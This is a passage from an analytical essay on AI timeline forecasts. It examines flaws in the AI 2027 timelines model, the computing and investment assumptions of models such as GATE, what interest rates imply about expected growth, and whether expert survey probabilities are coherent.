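titotal found that the code never uses this curve. Each forecaster enters a range of dates by hand. Lifland's runs from September 2025 to January 2031 and Jurkovic's from August 2025 to November 2026, while the curve gave early 2026 to early 2027. Lifland told titotal that the curve had informed these estimates. titotal had first called the presentation a falsehood, but withdrew the word because the write-up did list the ranges in a table. He still thought readers would assume that the program used the curve.

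The curve is weak evidence. When titotal let the fitting program choose the ceiling, scores levelled off close to their current value and never reached 1.5. Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of AI 2027, replied that such a low ceiling makes no sense because existing reference solutions already score 1.0. This is a good reason to reject titotal's fit, but it means the ceiling has to be assumed. If the ceiling were below 1.5, AI would never match the best human. The original claim, preserved in *Forecasting time to automated superhuman coders*, was that changing the ceiling has little effect on the forecast. The corrected version limits this claim to the range of ceilings that the forecasters had tried.

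titotal also found a conflict between two of the method's inputs. Lifland's estimate for mastering large codebases assumes that time horizons double every three months at that stage. But three months is also the central estimate for the earlier date at which AI matches the best human on RE-Bench. If doubling times shrink by 10% each time, they should be shorter by the later stage. titotal counts eight doublings in between and gives 1.2 months, although eight reductions of 10% give 1.3. Using the central estimates for the two horizons, about 2.5 and 90 hours, there are only about five doublings, and the result is 1.8 months. The estimate is inconsistent with the 10% rule on either count, but this affects only one of seven gaps, with a central value of three months.

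*Comments on AI 2027* makes the more general objection that people tend to discover new gaps once AI has closed the ones they listed. Lifland's model allows 5.5 months for unknown gaps, a figure that nobody can check in advance.

### A graph the model did not produce

The AI 2027 website illustrated its forecast with a graph in which a rising curve passed close to METR's measurements. The caption said that each doubling takes 15% less time than the one before, but the model used 10%. With an initial doubling time of 4.5 months, the singularity comes after 45 months at 10% and after 30 months at 15%.

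Lifland confirmed to titotal that the model had not produced the curve, which was only meant to give a rough sense of the model. The graph also showed Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon as 30 minutes instead of 15 and left out GPT-2 and GPT-3. Lifland later compared the curve with simulated runs in which the superhuman coder arrives in March 2027, as in the scenario, and agreed that the curve was not representative.

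By then, people had already used the curve as evidence. Scott Alexander, who helped write the scenario, called it "AI 2027's prediction", and Kokotajlo cited a new AI model's result as consistent with it. Even a perfect match between that curve and later data would not have tested the timelines model.

### Two curves with the same fit

To see how much he could infer from METR's data, titotal fitted two curves to it. One has the same form as the 10% rule but uses fitted values, with a first doubling time of 4.6 months and each doubling taking 8.4% less time than the last. In the other, which he calls "quadexp", the logarithm of the time horizon is a quadratic function of time. Both curves have three adjustable numbers and fit about equally well, but by 2030 the first gives an infinite time horizon and the second gives one of a few months.

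The fitted numbers are close to Lifland and Jurkovic's, so the 10% rule can describe the past on its own. titotal found that the full model fits poorly, largely because it adds the research speed-up, which the code overstated. But a good fit is not evidence for the 10% rule over a curve that never becomes infinite.

titotal also drew six curves that someone could defend with a plausible argument about which data to trust, though he endorsed none of them. The dates show when each curve reaches the horizon that Jurkovic or Lifland requires.

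| Curve | Jurkovic's required horizon | Lifland's required horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Each doubling takes 20% less time | Mid-2026 | Mid-2026 |
| AI 2027's 10% rule with the speed-up | Mid-2026 | End of 2026 |
| Exponential growth at the 2024–25 pace | Mid-2027 | Mid-2029 |
| Quadexp | Mid-2029 | Mid-2031 |
| Exponential growth at METR's long-run pace | 2031 | 2035 |
| S-curve that levels off at ten hours | Never | Never |

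### Is an imperfect model better than none?

Lifland and Kokotajlo accepted several of these criticisms and paid titotal a $500 bounty. They apologised for the graph and agreed to explain that the "exponential" case speeds up and that the RE-Bench dates rely on judgement. They also withdrew one of their arguments for shrinking doubling times, which took the falling delay between training a model and releasing it as evidence of acceleration. titotal showed that a falling delay makes progress look faster than it is when measured by release dates.

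The forecasters disagreed that the model was too poor to publish. They argued that no one can estimate every important factor from data, so a useful model has to include judgement. They considered theirs the least bad model available and thought that publishing it let others criticise and improve it. At the time, their updated versions still gave roughly a 25–40% chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027.

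The exchange supports the argument for publishing, since titotal could find the conflict with Jurkovic's estimate only because the code was public. But being the best available model doesn't make its dates reliable. If the important numbers come from judgement, thousands of simulations show what that judgement implies but add no evidence for it. Lifland and Jurkovic have since added a disclaimer that the forecast relies substantially on intuition.

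The timelines model is only loosely connected to the scenario, so errors in its code do not refute the scenario, and the code gives it only limited support. In AXRP's *50* (2026), a podcast interview, Lifland said that the forecast served mainly to explain the team's reasoning and that the team did not transfer its results exactly into the scenario. The year 2027 was close to Kokotajlo's median when they began writing. His median had moved later by publication, but rewriting the scenario would have taken too much work.

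### The replacement model

Lifland had begun revising the model in May 2025, before titotal published his critique. The largest change was to add diminishing returns to research effort, which moved the median 13 months later in the first method and 8 months later in the second. Together, all the changes moved his median from August 2027 to February 2029 in the first method and from December 2028 to March 2030 in the second.

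AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), published that December, replaced both methods with a single model in three stages:

1. AI automates coding. The model extends METR's time horizons, but allows for slower growth in computing power and staff, and for AI speeding up research. The stage ends with an "automated coder" that can replace a company's entire coding staff.
2. AI improves at "research taste", the skill of choosing experiments and learning from them, until it matches the best human researcher.
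3. AI improves itself without human researchers until it approaches the limits of intelligence.

In the third stage, AI can keep speeding up through better research taste alone only if its taste improves fast enough to offset the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. This is the same balance as between λ and β in Jones's equation. The result is not built into the model. In some simulations superintelligence follows within months, while in others progress stalls until computing power grows.

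The new model's forecast for full automation of coding is three to five years later than the old model's. The AI Futures Project attributes this more to better modelling of how AI speeds up research than to new evidence. The difference therefore shows roughly how much the old model's structure affected its forecast.

Many inputs are still guesses. One is the time horizon an automated coder would need, which Lifland put at about 125 years of work. The model also assumes that progress on data keeps pace with progress on algorithms. Lifland set his own median at mid-2032, later than the model's late 2030, partly to allow for data shortages and undiscovered mistakes. Correcting for unknown mistakes is reasonable, but testing the code can't show whether the correction is the right size, because it isn't part of the model.

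### Can a time horizon be infinite?

The new model still assumes that time horizons eventually become infinite. The AI Futures Project argues that this must happen because some future AI will outperform people at tasks of every length.

Kokotajlo defends this with a simple example, in which people and AI both achieve more the longer they work. AI starts ahead because it knows more, but people gain more from each extra hour. If AI has a head start of D points, people gain h points an hour and AI gains a, people catch up after

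D/(h − a) hours

Suppose AI starts 10 points ahead and people gain 2 points an hour. If AI gains 1 point an hour, people catch up after 10 hours. If AI gains 1.5, they need 20 hours, and if it gains 1.9, they need 100. Once AI gains 2 points an hour, people never catch up, so the horizon is infinite. Steady improvement in AI's hourly gain can therefore produce an infinite horizon at a finite date.

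In the comments on the AI Futures Project post, a physicist objected that performance flattens over long periods and that any finite system has finite abilities. An AI with a horizon of 200 years would already be superhuman, because no person could finish such a task. Kokotajlo replied that the example still works with curves that flatten. He also accepted that an exponential trend with a lower required horizon is reasonable, and users can choose that setting.

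Much of the disagreement comes from two meanings of "time horizon". Kokotajlo compares AI with people, while METR measures the length of tasks that AI completes at a fixed success rate. If an AI completes 40% of very long tasks and people complete 20%, the AI outperforms people at that length, but its 50% horizon is shorter. Lifland and Jurkovic acknowledged in April 2025 that horizons under METR's definition might never become infinite. Forecasters therefore need a further assumption if they use data based on METR's definition but argue for infinite horizons using Kokotajlo's.

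Another reader asked whether METR's measurements understate what AI can do, because METR originally used only basic software to direct the AI's work. Lifland replied that METR had since tested other setups, but called the concern valid and said it could justify lowering the required horizon somewhat.

### Comparing the forecasts with events

METR's later measurements support the April 2025 model's fast initial pace. titotal had argued for estimating the long-run trend instead of the current pace, because the recent acceleration might be temporary. But METR's updated plot gives a doubling time of four months, closer to the model's 4.5 months than to the older trend's seven.

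The data provide much less evidence about whether doubling times are shrinking. METR's 50% horizon doubled twice between August 2025 and February 2026, but the confidence interval for the later figure is wide enough to allow doubling times from six weeks to eight months. The 10% rule, without the research speed-up, predicts a doubling time of just under four months for this period, so the data don't rule out either the rule or a constant doubling time.

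Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* makes the stronger claim that growth in 50% time horizons is already well into a super-exponential phase. Its argument is about software tasks in which AI can check its own work and keep trying. AI could improve more slowly at work that depends on judgement, so the argument supports forecasts of automated coding more than forecasts of automated research.

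One version of the old model has probably failed already. With the 10% rule, the research speed-up and Jurkovic's central values, it predicted that AI would complete six-week tasks 80% of the time by mid-2026. In October, OpenAI's agents were still completing less than half of the company's two-to-four-hour research tasks. Those tasks differ from METR's, but the gap is very large. The full forecast has not failed, because it also gave weight to slower growth. Lifland's 80% interval for the first method ran from 2025 to 2039, so few results before the 2030s could count strongly against it.

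AI 2027 also predicted that AI would make algorithmic progress 1.5 times as fast by early 2026. METR's estimate that Anthropic's pace had doubled in a year cannot be used to test this prediction, because it does not separate AI's contribution from that of extra researchers and computing power.

In December 2025 Lifland judged that his overall estimate of 2030 for the arrival of the superhuman coder looked better than the old model's estimate of December 2028. Kokotajlo wrote in the comments on the AI Futures Project post that events would probably take a few years longer than in the scenario. For example, AI that never stops learning arrives by January 2027 in the scenario, but he now thought 2029 or 2030 more likely.

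A few months later, both forecasters brought their dates forward again. AI Productivity (2026), a trade website, reports that Kokotajlo's median forecast for the automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030, partly because they adopted a newer version of METR's measurements.

Lifland's overall median was therefore 2030 before and after the repairs, although the newer forecast is for an easier target, because an automated coder does not have to be 30 times as fast as the best engineer. His original judgement allowed for undiscovered mistakes, so it could be roughly right even though the code was wrong. If a superhuman coder arrives in 2027, the first method's April 2025 medians will also have been accurate, even though the program overstated how much AI speeds up research.

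## Can the forecasts pay for the computing power they assume?

The AI Futures Project's replacement model allows for slower growth in computing power, but many forecasts simply extend the past trend. Someone has to buy that computing power, so a forecast of AI progress is also a forecast of spending, chips and electricity. The three are linked by an identity:

growth in computing power = growth in spending × growth in computation per dollar

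with each growth rate written as a yearly multiple. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the computing power used for training has grown fivefold a year. Epoch AI estimates that the computation a dollar buys doubles about every 2.5 years, which is a 1.32-fold rise each year. Spending on the largest training runs must therefore grow 3.8-fold a year to keep the trend going. Such a run now costs about $500 million. At that pace it would cost $100 billion after four years and over $20 trillion after eight.

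Companies can postpone the problem by moving computing power from experiments to training. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* suggests this could sustain fivefold growth for another year or two. The shift can't continue indefinitely, because the share used for training can't exceed 100%.

The same check applies to electricity. Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Colossus, a data centre in Tennessee, needs about 300 megawatts. If computation per unit of electricity improves as fast as computation per dollar, a site that grows with the trend in training computation would need about 235 gigawatts after five years, enough to supply roughly 175 million American homes.

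### From biological anchors to GATE

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, estimated how much computation it would take to train an AI that could transform the economy. She based her estimate on "biological anchors", such as the computation done by a human brain or by evolution. Epoch AI takes 10^36.5 operations as a rough central estimate from her work, with a range from 10^33 to 10^41. To forecast when someone could afford a training run of that size, Cotra had to project spending as well as progress in chips and algorithms. Epoch AI's *Direct approach interactive model* has a similar structure, with projected investment as one of its four parts.

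In both models, the forecaster chooses the path of investment. Davidson's 2023 compute-centric model added feedback. In it, AI that can do only some tasks already speeds up research on chips and software and attracts more investment. Its results depend heavily on how much more computation it takes to get from AI that can do 20% of tasks to AI that can do them all.

Epoch AI published the Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model (GATE) in March 2025. As *GATE* (2025) describes, it has three modules:

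1. **Computing power.** Investment buys chips and pays for research on better chips and software. Expanding the stock of chips quickly costs disproportionately more, and 30% of the stock wears out each year.
2. **Automation.** Some of the computing power trains AI, and the share of tasks AI can do rises with the logarithm of training computation. The rest runs AI workers.
3. **Output.** AI workers, people and capital produce world output, which the model divides between consumption, ordinary capital and AI.

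An imaginary planner makes every investment decision to maximise people's well-being from consumption over all future years. By default, the planner knows for certain that AI will eventually be able to do every task.

### What full automation costs in GATE

Under GATE's default settings, training AI that can do all tasks takes 10^36.5 operations. Letting the AI compute for longer on each task can cut this by a factor of up to about 300, to 10^34. A dollar of 2025 chips performs 10^18 operations a year, so a one-year training run would need $10,000 trillion of chips, about 90 times annual world output.

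In the model, better software can cut this cost by a factor of at most 10,000, to $1 trillion. Better chips can cut it by up to another factor of 100,000, to $10 million. So whether anyone can afford full automation depends far more on these two limits than on how much money a company can raise. Epoch AI calls the software limit highly speculative and considers values from 100 to a trillion plausible.

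The documentation also has a smaller problem with its growth rate for software. Epoch AI intends software efficiency to double every 16 months at first, and converts this into growth of 70% a year. That is correct for annual compounding, but the equation for software progress uses a continuous rate, and a continuous rate of 70% doubles efficiency every 12 months. The 27.5% rate for chips is continuous and matches its stated doubling time of 2.5 years. If the code follows the published equation, software initially improves faster than Epoch AI intended.

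The other problem is the elasticity of substitution between tasks, which is set at 0.61 in GATE. Epoch AI bases this value on economy-wide estimates of the elasticity between capital and labour, but Jones and Tonetti treat such estimates only as upper limits for the elasticity between tasks.

### Why $25 trillion?

Under GATE's default settings, AI investment in 2025 would be $25 trillion, or 24% of world output, according to Potlogea and Ho (2025) in *AI and explosive growth redux*. The five US technology companies that account for most spending on AI infrastructure invested $381 billion that year, according to Wachter and Wachter (2026) in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*. GATE's figure is about 65 times as high.

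The planner invests so much because workers worldwide earn around $50 trillion a year, and AI could do all of that work after full automation. Bringing full automation forward by even a year or two is therefore worth trillions.

Potlogea and Ho consider several reasons why real investors spend less. AI companies may capture only part of the value they create, but allowing for this hardly changes the first year's investment. Adding doubt about whether full automation is possible lowers that investment to about 15% of world output, which is still far above actual spending. They also mention possible regulation and taxes, the unknown cost of robots, and investors' reluctance to bet on something unprecedented. They say they cannot identify the main cause. Another reason, given in Epoch AI's launch post, *GATE* (2025), is that the model assumes AI without a body can replace people in every task.

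Potlogea and Ho still treat the result as some evidence that the world invests too little in AI. The evidence is weak, because a mistaken model would produce the same gap, and GATE does not match observed investment even in its first year.

The gap does not make GATE inconsistent. The planner's spending adds up to world output, and the model describes what would be best under its assumptions, which need not be what companies will do. But a forecaster who accepts GATE's growth while rejecting its investment would be inconsistent. In the default run, the world economy grows by 23% in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho consider extremely unlikely, and that growth depends on the trillions spent in the preceding years.

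Some results depend less on the date. In GATE, growth exceeds 20% a year once AI can do 30% of tasks, and passes 30% a year when AI can do somewhere between 50% and 70% of them. With all the optional obstacles switched on, growth is still 12% a year when AI can do 40% of tasks.

### Extrapolating capital spending

After their first-quarter results in 2026, Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta planned to spend about $725 billion on data centres, equipment and other capital that year, 77% more than in 2025. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that their guidance was $720–740 billion by late October. The table assumes spending keeps growing at 77% a year and compares it with an annual US output of $34 trillion, about the 2030 level in Anthropic's modest scenario.

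| Year | Capital spending | Share of $34 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $0.7 trillion | 2% |
| 2028 | $2.3 trillion | 7% |
| 2030 | $7.1 trillion | 21% |
| 2032 | $22 trillion | 66% |
| 2033 | $39 trillion | 116% |

Spending passes US output after about 6.7 years. Using Wachter and Wachter's projection of $31.5 trillion for US output in 2026 changes this by only about a month. World output, about $110 trillion, is a firmer limit because the companies also build and earn money abroad, but spending passes it only two years later.

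A model that extrapolates this growth must therefore include at least one of three changes:

- **Slower growth in spending.** Computing power then grows more slowly too, unless chips improve faster.
- **Cheaper computation.** Spending growth of 77% and today's improvement in chips together raise computing power 2.3-fold a year. If spending grew by only 3% a year, computation per dollar would have to rise more than 2.2-fold a year, compared with 1.32-fold now.
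- **Faster economic growth.** This helps less than one might expect. If US output grew by 30% a year from now on, spending would still overtake it in twelve and a half years.

Spending on computing power runs into limits long before it equals economic output. By 2030, the extrapolated spending exceeds all current US private fixed investment, which Wachter and Wachter put at about $5.5 trillion a year.

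The companies' own cash already limits their spending. A Turkish press report, *Yapay zekâ için servet harcadılar! 9 ayda 497 milyar dolarlık yatırım*, puts their capital spending in the first nine months of 2026 at $496.7 billion, 93% more than a year earlier. Their operations brought in $498 billion in cash, up only 24%. Fitzgerald's total for capital spending in the same period is over $515 billion. Part of the difference comes from Microsoft, whose headline figure is about $12 billion higher than its purchases of property and equipment. Comparing one year's spending from one series with the next year's from the other would give the wrong growth rate.

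Further growth therefore requires borrowing, new shares or much higher revenue. According to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema*, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle issued $218 billion of bonds in those nine months, and Bank of America expects the largest data-centre companies to spend up to $1.16 trillion in 2027. Wachter and Wachter estimate that five companies will spend $1.09 trillion that year, a rise of 44%. Spending would still be growing fast, but would already be well below the 77% path.

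### How limits on spending move the dates

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, calculate what a slowdown would do to AI's time horizons. They assume that algorithms improve through experiments that need computing power, with the same diminishing returns as in Jones's equation. If time horizons and computing power have both grown exponentially, then

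growth rate of time horizon = c × growth rate of computing power

where c is a constant. Halving the growth rate of computing power doubles the time horizon's doubling time, for example from 7 months to 14.

Under OpenAI's own spending projections, in which growth slows from about 2028, the forecast arrival of AI with a 50% time horizon of one month moves from 2029 to 2033. The same milestone at 80% reliability is delayed by seven years, because more of the progress towards it falls in the slower period.

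Whitfill and colleagues support the claim that c is constant by comparing models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, but they don't consider this evidence decisive. The logarithm of the time horizon rises roughly in line with the logarithm of training computation, though it levels off somewhat for the largest models.

More recent data are harder to reconcile with the rule. OpenAI's computing power and time horizons had both doubled about every seven months, or grown 3.3-fold a year. METR's newer estimate is that time horizons double every four months, which under the rule would require computing power to grow eightfold a year. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the total stock of AI chips grows only 3.3-fold a year. Unless leading companies' computing power grew much faster than that, something else sped up progress, and a slowdown in spending might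 delay the milestones less than the calculation suggests.

The rule also excludes self-sustaining acceleration by assumption, because AI workers contribute nothing to research without more computing power. A forecaster who adds a software feedback loop from another model has to recalculate this model's delays.

Construction may slow growth even if money is available. Epoch AI estimates that buying chips takes about six months, building a large data centre takes one to two years, and building an advanced chip factory takes four to five years. On average, each tenfold rise in a company's computing power adds about a year to the time between planning and use. Investors will probably want to see the returns on one round before paying for the next, so the delays accumulate. If OpenAI's $15 billion of computing power kept growing 2.2-fold a year, it would reach $1 trillion around 2030, but with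 longer lead times it would reach that level around 2035.

The five-year delay, to 2035, assumes that each round takes longer in proportion to its lead time, starting from a lead time of about a year. Adding one year for each tenfold rise would give only about 2032. Near the end of the article, Epoch AI also gives the rise in lead time as eight months instead of a year, which would shorten the delay.

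### What interest rates say about growth

Fast growth should show up in interest rates before it arrives. People who expect to be much richer have less reason to save, so borrowers must offer them more. In its simplest form, the relationship is

r = ρ + θg

where r is the real interest rate (the rate after inflation), ρ measures how much people prefer consumption now to consumption later, g is the growth rate of consumption, and θ measures how strongly people prefer even consumption over time. With ρ at 1% and θ = 1, growth of 2% gives an interest rate of 3%, and growth of 30% gives 31%. The rise is 28 percentage points. With θ = 2 it would be 56.

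Chow, Halperin and Mazlish use this equation to argue that bond investors do not expect AI to transform the economy soon. The real interest rate on both 10-year and 30-year US government bonds was 1.6% at the end of 2022. A risk of extinction should also raise rates, because people have less reason to save for a future they may not see. So either transformative AI is a long way off or markets are badly wrong, in which case investors could profit by betting on higher rates.

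GATE also counts growth twice in its discount rate. Epoch AI sets the planner's discount rate at 5% because developed countries use consumption discount rates of 3–7%. Those rates correspond to r in the equation, which already allows for growth, but GATE uses the 5% as ρ and then allows for growth again. With GATE's θ of 1.45 and growth of 2%, r is 7.9%, above the range that Epoch AI cites. The mistake makes the planner too impatient, so correcting it would probably raise the optimal investment above $25 trillion and widen the gap with actual spending.

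### How much can bond markets rule out?

The jump to 31% assumes everyone is certain of the boom. Chow and colleagues say uncertainty does not change the core logic, but it changes the numbers greatly. Suppose ρ is 1%, θ is 1, and growth will be either 30% or 2% a year for the whole life of a bond.

| Chance of 30% growth | 10-year real rate | 30-year real rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3.0% | 3.0% |
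| 10% | 4.0% | 3.4% |
| 20% | 5.1% | 3.7% |
| 50% | 9.3% | 5.3% |
| 100% | 31% | 31% |

In a boom, people would be so rich that the bond's fixed payment would hardly matter to them. They therefore value the bond mainly for what it would pay if the boom doesn't happen, so its price is weak evidence about the boom.

Low interest rates are therefore strong evidence that investors were not confident of explosive growth within ten years, but only weak evidence that they saw less than a 10% or 20% chance of it within thirty years. Even without AI, the simple equation predicts a rate of 3%, but the actual rate was 1.6%. That error is twice as large as the effect that a 20% chance of explosive growth would have on the 30-year rate.

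Wachter and Wachter reach a similar conclusion with a fuller model based on companies' investment. They expect long-run growth of about 7% a year, but with great uncertainty. The safe interest rate rises by only about half a percentage point, while the extra return that investors demand for holding shares rises by about three points. In their model, a large AI boom can therefore coincide with a calm bond market.

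Other replies question what the growth would consist of and who would benefit. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that "economic growth" is not a single thing. For example, if growth brought new products that people badly wanted, an extra dollar might be worth nearly as much to them as before, and rates would rise less. Growth might also benefit only a few people, but Chow and colleagues answer that those few would own most of the wealth and so would largely set the interest rate.

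Maresca (2025), in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*, considers a different motive for saving. If households' wealth when AI arrives determines how much AI labour they control, they compete to accumulate wealth beforehand. In Maresca's model, interest rates rise substantially despite this added motive to save, because lenders want compensation for giving up assets that would secure them a share of the AI labour.

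In up to a few decades of data from four countries, Chow and colleagues also found that higher real rates tended to precede faster growth. Based on that relationship, a 10-year rate of 1.6% implies US growth of 2.6% a year. But the data contain nothing close to 30% growth, and the observations overlap heavily. The yields date from a month after OpenAI released ChatGPT, so they cannot show what investors expect in late 2026.

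### Conflicts with markets and conflicts within a forecast

A forecaster who predicts 30% growth while the 30-year real interest rate is 1.6% disagrees with investors, but the forecast can still be internally consistent. It becomes inconsistent if the forecaster uses today's interest rate to show that the chips will pay for themselves. At a 3% discount rate, a dollar of profit in ten years is worth 74 cents now. At 31%, the rate that certain growth of 30% would imply with θ = 1, it is worth 4.5 cents. A forecaster who predicts that growth but discounts those profits at 3% therefore overstates their present value about 16-fold. GATE avoids this mistake because its planner values future consumption less when people are richer.

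Wachter and Wachter's calculation contains a milder tension of this kind. To explain planned investment through 2027, they estimate that AI raises productivity in its own sector by a factor of about 2.7, assuming that investors worldwide supply capital at an unchanged rate of return. They separately calculate that the boom would raise the returns investors require. Higher required returns discourage investment, so explaining the same spending would take a productivity gain larger than 2.7-fold. The first calculation holds if foreign capital is available at the old rate of return, but then the second cannot describe the market where AI companies borrow.

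## Do forecasters' probabilities fit together?

Interest rates show investors' expectations only indirectly. Surveys and panels ask people for their probabilities directly, but the answers come without equations or code to check. The probabilities must still be coherent, meaning that they obey the laws of probability.

### Probabilities as betting prices

In the 1930s the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti justified the laws of probability with an argument about betting. He treated a forecaster's probability for an event as the price at which they would buy or sell a ticket that pays $1 if the event happens. A forecaster who gives a 60% chance that AI will automate all coding by 2030, and a 60% chance that it won't, would pay $1.20 for the two tickets. Exactly one of them pays $1, so the forecaster loses 20 cents whatever happens. De Finetti showed that an opponent can guarantee the forecaster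 a loss if and only if the forecaster's probabilities break the laws.

The argument depends on a dollar being worth the same whatever the outcome. That assumption fails for bets on an economic boom, as it does for bonds, so the bets are more useful for illustrating the laws of probability than for measuring anyone's beliefs about explosive growth.

Under the laws of probability, an event can't be more likely than another event that always accompanies it. If AI can do all work, it can also do all software work, so a forecaster who gives 30% to all work by 2040 and 20% to all software work by 2040 has made a mistake. For the same reason, the date by which a forecaster gives AI a 50% chance of doing all software work can't be later than the corresponding date for all work.

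Conditional forecasts must also agree with unconditional ones. Suppose a forecaster gives a 60% chance that AI automates AI research by 2035, and a 50% chance of growth above 30% by 2040 if it does. The chance of both is 0.6 × 0.5 = 30%, so the forecaster's overall probability of such growth by 2040 must be at least 30%.

A forecaster's overall expectation must equal the average of their expectations for each scenario, weighted by the scenarios' probabilities. If a forecaster gives automated research a 60% probability and expects growth of 5% with it and 2% without it, their overall expectation should be 0.6 × 5% + 0.4 × 2%, or 3.8%.

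### Every task and every occupation

The research group AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. Some respondents estimate when unaided machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Others estimate when every occupation will be fully automatable, meaning that someone could build machines that do it better and more cheaply than people.

An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that can do every task can also do every occupation. The forecast date for occupations should therefore be no later than the forecast date for tasks. In all four surveys, it is more than fifty years later. The table gives the years in which the combined forecasts reach 50%.

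| Survey | Every task | Every occupation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 years |
| 2022 | 2059 | 2164 | 105 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| December 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

The occupation figures for the first survey come from *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), and those for the next two come from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). AI Impacts published the latest survey in September 2026. It covers 1,580 researchers and probably underrepresents people at the leading AI companies, according to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) on the Hungarian news site Portfolio.

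In the 2023 survey, the chance of automating every occupation reaches 10% in 2037 and 50% in 2116. If it rises in a straight line between those dates, it is about 15% in 2047. The chance of machines doing every task by 2047 is 50%. If one person held both views, an opponent could buy a ticket from them for 15 cents that pays $1 if every occupation is automated by 2047, sell them a similar ticket on tasks for 50 cents, and keep the difference of 35 cents. Whenever the opponent had to pay out on tasks, the ticket on occupations would pay the opponent the same amount.

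*AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* points out that the two questions went to different people, so the gap doesn't show that anyone contradicted themselves. But if the questions were assigned at random, the two groups of several hundred researchers should have much the same beliefs, and a gap of decades must come mostly from differences between the questions.

One possible cause is the questions that came just before. Before respondents were asked about all occupations, they estimated when AI could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then named an occupation they expected to be among the last replaced. That draws attention to the hardest cases. The phrase "every task" covers the same hard cases but doesn't bring any of them to mind.

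Respondents may also have read the question about occupations as asking when firms will replace people. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reads it this way, and attributes the later date to the need for "economic deployment". This is a misreading, because the survey's instructions were to consider feasibility and not adoption, but busy researchers could make the same mistake as these specialists in forecasting. Portfolio reports that the organisers don't know why the gap is so large, and think that differences in definition and wording may contribute.

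Both questions describe something close to the full automation that sets off explosive growth in many growth models. A modeller who uses the survey will therefore forecast explosive growth in the middle of this century if they pick 2042, or around the end of it if they pick 2098. The survey can't show which date is right, and quoting only one hides the disagreement.

### When 2050 means 2057

The Forecasting Research Institute runs a panel of AI experts, economists and superforecasters (people with an exceptional record of accurate predictions). In spring 2026 it asked them about AGI, which it defined as a commercially available system that beats a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. Under this definition, the system can cost up to five times as much to run as equivalent human labour.

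Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming this happens, the median expert expects it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065.

The year 2050 is therefore not the date by which these forecasts give AGI an even chance. Multiplying each conditional probability by 0.8 gives the unconditional one:

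| Year | Chance by then, if AGI arrives before 2100 | Chance by then overall |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |

The overall chance reaches 50% when the conditional chance is 0.5/0.8, or 62.5%. If the conditional chance rises in a straight line between 2050 and 2065, that happens in about 2057. The correction grows quickly as the chance of AGI before 2100 falls. If that chance were 60%, the conditional chance would have to reach 83%, which would put the median date after 2065. If it were below 50%, there would be no median date this century.

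The heading over this result in the Institute's post omits the condition on the 2050 date, which appears in the text below. Comparing 2050 with an unconditional forecast, such as the AI Impacts date of 2042, makes the two forecasts look about seven years closer than they are.

The panel also forecast METR's time horizons at an 80% success rate, and its answers are coherent but hard to explain. The best horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey opened in April. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, which implies a doubling time of about seven months, and gave even odds of 8 hours by 2030. Going from 3.4 to 8 hours takes only one and a quarter doublings, so each doubling would take about 29 months even if AI reached 8 hours at the very start of 2030. Superforecasters expected 3.5 hours by the end of 2026 and 8 hours by 2028, which implies a doubling time of 10 to 20 months between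 those dates.

An expert who gives both answers is forecasting that progress on this measure will be about four times slower from 2027. Such a slowdown violates no law of probability, but the expert should have a reason for it. Before the survey closed, METR measured a horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, most of the way to the forecast for December.

### What exactly did the panel forecast?

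The AGI question is about what the panel will agree on, which may differ from what AI can do. The difference usually matters little, but the same kind of wording led to a mistake in reporting the answers to another question, about how fast AI will progress by 2030. According to a comment under *Introducing LEAP the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, the Institute first reported these answers as plain probabilities. After criticism, in which titotal seems to have played an important part, it changed the text to say that the average expert thinks 23% of panellists will choose the "rapid" scenario.

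The share of a panel expected to choose "rapid" differs from the probability that most of the panel will choose it. A forecaster could be certain that 23% of the panel will choose "rapid" and 77% "moderate". For this forecaster, the chance that most of the panel chooses "rapid" is zero, not 23%. Using the 23% in a calculation as the probability of rapid progress changes its meaning, and the calculation can then look coherent or incoherent by accident.

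Metaculus, a website where anyone can submit forecasts, has two well-known questions about AGI, one on when a "weakly general" AI will appear and one on when the first general AI will. Forecasters have generally expected the weak version some years earlier. The laws of probability would require this order only if every system that met the stronger definition also met the weaker one.

The definitions don't guarantee that the weaker version arrives first. The weaker one includes a simple Turing test, a test of resolving ambiguous pronouns, a mathematics exam for American school-leavers, and learning the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from the screen within a limited amount of play. The stronger one includes a longer and tougher Turing test, assembling a model car, and high scores on a broad set of exam questions and on programming problems, but not the Atari game. A system could assemble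 the car and fail at the game, so forecasters who put the stronger version first would not be incoherent, though they would have to think such a gap likely. The automated coder in the AI Futures forecasts is a different event, so the earlier dates for it don't contradict the forecasts for either question.

### Do the scenarios average to the whole?

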